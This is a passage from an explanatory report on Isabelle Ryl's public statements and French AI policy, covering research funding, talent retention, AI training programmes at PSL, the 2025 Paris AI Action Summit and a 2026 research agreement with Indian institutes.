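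The international fund the Commission proposed also has a counterpart in Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI. The foundation started at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 with commitments of $400 million. Martin Tisné, a member of the Commission, led the project. Governments, charities and companies fund it, much as the Commission had imagined. The World AI Organization that the Commission proposed has not been created.

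The results are weaker in public research, the part of the plan closest to Ryl's work. The Commission asked the state to double its funding for public research while the state was cutting the total IA Cluster budget. In November 2025 the Cour des comptes was still criticising France's record on recruiting researchers from abroad.

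## What has she said herself about talent, training, regulation and risk?

Ryl has spoken in public mostly about research and training. Two short statements give her views in full sentences, one from PR[AI]RIE's opening in 2019 and one from the Paris School of AI's opening in 2025. The titles of two press interviews also indicate her views on which disciplines AI needs and on the Paris AI Action Summit. She has no documented position on the EU's AI Act or on catastrophic risk.

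### Research and its partners

In *Inauguration de PRAIRIE* (2019), Université de Paris' press release for the institute's opening on 2 October, Ryl described PR[AI]RIE as a project that united very different partners behind the goal of advancing knowledge of AI "with a real impact on society". She said it would work with the other 3IA institutes and with two more AI institutes in the Paris region, Dataia and SCAI. She also said the mixture of scientists at the event symbolised the institute's openness.

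According to the release, the academic partners would do fundamental research and share it freely with scientists around the world, while research with companies would deal with applications. Sixteen companies had joined, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Uber.

This openness to large foreign technology companies carries a risk, because Villani feared they would hire away France's researchers. But a partnership lets researchers work on a company's problems without giving up a public post. Ryl did not mention pay, recruitment or emigration in her statement. Villani, and later the Commission as a group, argued that better-funded institutes would stop the brain drain.

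### Does France keep the researchers it trains?

There is better evidence on how France recruits AI researchers than on whether it keeps those it trains. In an early review of the 3IA institutes, the French AI news site ActuIA counted the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers the institutes had funded, but gave no figures for where they went next. Measuring retention would require tracing them a few years after their contracts ended.

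ActuIA also credited the institutes with recruiting foreign researchers with brilliant records, but did not say how many. The Cour des comptes' figure of 8% is about a dozen chairs across the four institutes. PR[AI]RIE has also tried to attract people earlier in their careers, with grants for master's students and six new junior chairs. Its summer school, run with the Grenoble institute, drew 300 participants of 52 nationalities in 2021.

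Michael Jordan, Bruno Loureiro and Dominik Peters spoke at the launch of the enlarged institute in June 2025 as international researchers who had chosen to work in France, according to PR[AI]RIE-PSAI. Jordan is a member of the US National Academy of Sciences and a research director at Inria. The organisers picked them as success stories, so they are evidence that France can attract strong researchers, but not of how often it does.

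France is at a disadvantage on pay when competing for AI researchers. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*. Such offers are rare, but each year of this one was worth hundreds of times €80,000, the annual pay that the Commission wanted public researchers to be able to exceed more easily.

American policy may help France, however. Ifri (2026), a French institute for international relations, argues that US restrictions could make the United States less attractive to researchers for a long time. The restrictions could also hurt American technology companies, which depend heavily on foreign talent and public research money. Ifri sees an unprecedented opportunity for France and Europe to recruit, above all in AI, though it thinks it is too early to talk of a mass departure. Its argument is about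 researchers who might leave America and doesn't show that those trained in France will stay.

### Training

Ryl has argued for both breadth and depth in training. The website POC Media published an interview with her on 2 October 2024. Its title, as listed in Université PSL's *Press review*, attributes to her a call for a wider range of disciplines to support the spread of AI. An editor may have shortened her point, but the title includes a reason, which is that the spread of AI requires training and research to reach beyond computer science.

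When the Paris School of AI opened in September 2025, Ryl said AI was constantly changing, so the school had to do more than "teach what exists today". It had to prepare students for rapid changes to come, which she thought impossible without a strong scientific foundation. Her reasoning seems to be that the science stays useful longer than particular tools do.

The two aims compete for time, since a student who takes law, economics and ethics has fewer hours for mathematics. A course that tries to cover everything may produce people who are expert in nothing. PSL therefore offers different mixtures, from the mainly technical new bachelor's degree to the master's in AI and society. The school also teaches working professionals, and it developed one certificate, for AI project managers, with a car industry association.

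Students want courses that combine AI with other subjects. A double bachelor's degree in AI and organisational sciences drew 2,500 applications for 32 places in its first year, or about 78 per place. This figure exaggerates demand, because French school-leavers usually apply to several courses at once. Université PSL puts the share of women at 50%.

Popularity does not show that employers need these graduates, though the Commission did expect growing demand for people who combine AI with another field. It expected even more demand for specialists, which supports Ryl's point about scientific foundations. The school's two newest degrees are too recent to judge by their graduates' careers.

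### The Paris AI Action Summit

The Paris AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, was the third in a series of international meetings on AI. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, focused on the dangers of the most advanced systems. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. France and India co-chaired the Paris meeting and broadened its agenda to include jobs, innovation and AI in the public interest. Anne Bouverot, the Commission's co-chair, organised it as President Macron's special envoy, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), the record of a parliamentary hearing held the week before the summit.

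About sixty countries signed a non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, mostly private, and the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU.

Ryl approved of at least one aspect of the summit. On 18 February the education and research news service News Tank published an interview with her whose title quotes her as saying "for once, science was not set aside". "For once" suggests she thought it usually was, though the title does not show which occasions she had in mind. The rest of the title concerns PSL's new courses, so she was also promoting her own school. BFM TV had broadcast her review of the summit on 13 February, but the title of that broadcast gives only the subject.

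There is good evidence that science had a prominent place at the summit. In the days before the leaders met, Institut Polytechnique de Paris hosted the conference "AI, Science and Society" as part of the summit, with more than 3,800 participants from universities, companies and public institutions. The institute's president, Thierry Coulhon, spoke there of "incredible consequences" for the economy, society and perhaps even humanity, as quoted in News Tank's *IA : « Conséquences incroyables sur l'économie, la société, l'humanité »* (2025). Governments also had a new scientific assessment of AI's dangers, the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in late January.

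Critics complained that the summit neglected safety. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity and wanted governments to deal more urgently with security risks and economic disruption. The British government said the declaration did not do enough on national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

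Ryl's remark about the place of science does not answer this criticism, and she may not have intended it to. Scientists can have a large conference of their own while governments do little about the dangers some of them describe. The declaration called for AI to be safe and secure but set no binding requirements.

### Regulation and risk

Ryl does not discuss the AI Act, open models, bias, job losses or loss of human control in either of her two full statements. She may have discussed some of them in interviews, but their titles do not show it. PSL's press review also includes a BFM TV item on gender bias in AI and an Alliancy programme on what should follow the summit. It does not name the speakers, so neither is evidence of her views.

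On 4 April 2024, three weeks after the Commission delivered its report, Ryl moderated a panel on sovereignty at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris (PRAIRIE, 2024). In AI policy, sovereignty means a country's ability to develop and control its own technology. Her panellists included Cédric O, a former digital minister and co-founder of Mistral, and Stéphanie Schaer, who heads the French government's digital directorate. Ryl also opened and closed the event. The other four panels dealt with innovation, generative AI, the future of AI and AI's impact on science. No panel had safety or regulation as its title, though speakers could have raised either.

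In February 2026 Ryl went to the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi with a delegation from Université PSL. There PR[AI]RIE signed an agreement with the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on sharing training data securely, according to the university's *AI India Impact Summit 2026*.

The partners plan to work on federated AI, which lets organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each hospital, for example, trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and sends only the changes to a central computer, which combines them. The partners also plan to study adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs altered to fool it. Their systems are supposed to comply with European and Indian data protection law.

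This agreement is an institutional commitment, and PSL's account of it includes no comment from Ryl. The university's president, El Mouhoub Mouhoud, argued for it on political grounds, saying that without clear rules AI could come to depend on a few companies that control data, infrastructure and standards. The planned research would protect models and data from attackers and leaks. The agreement's stated objectives do not include alignment, the problem of making a capable AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.
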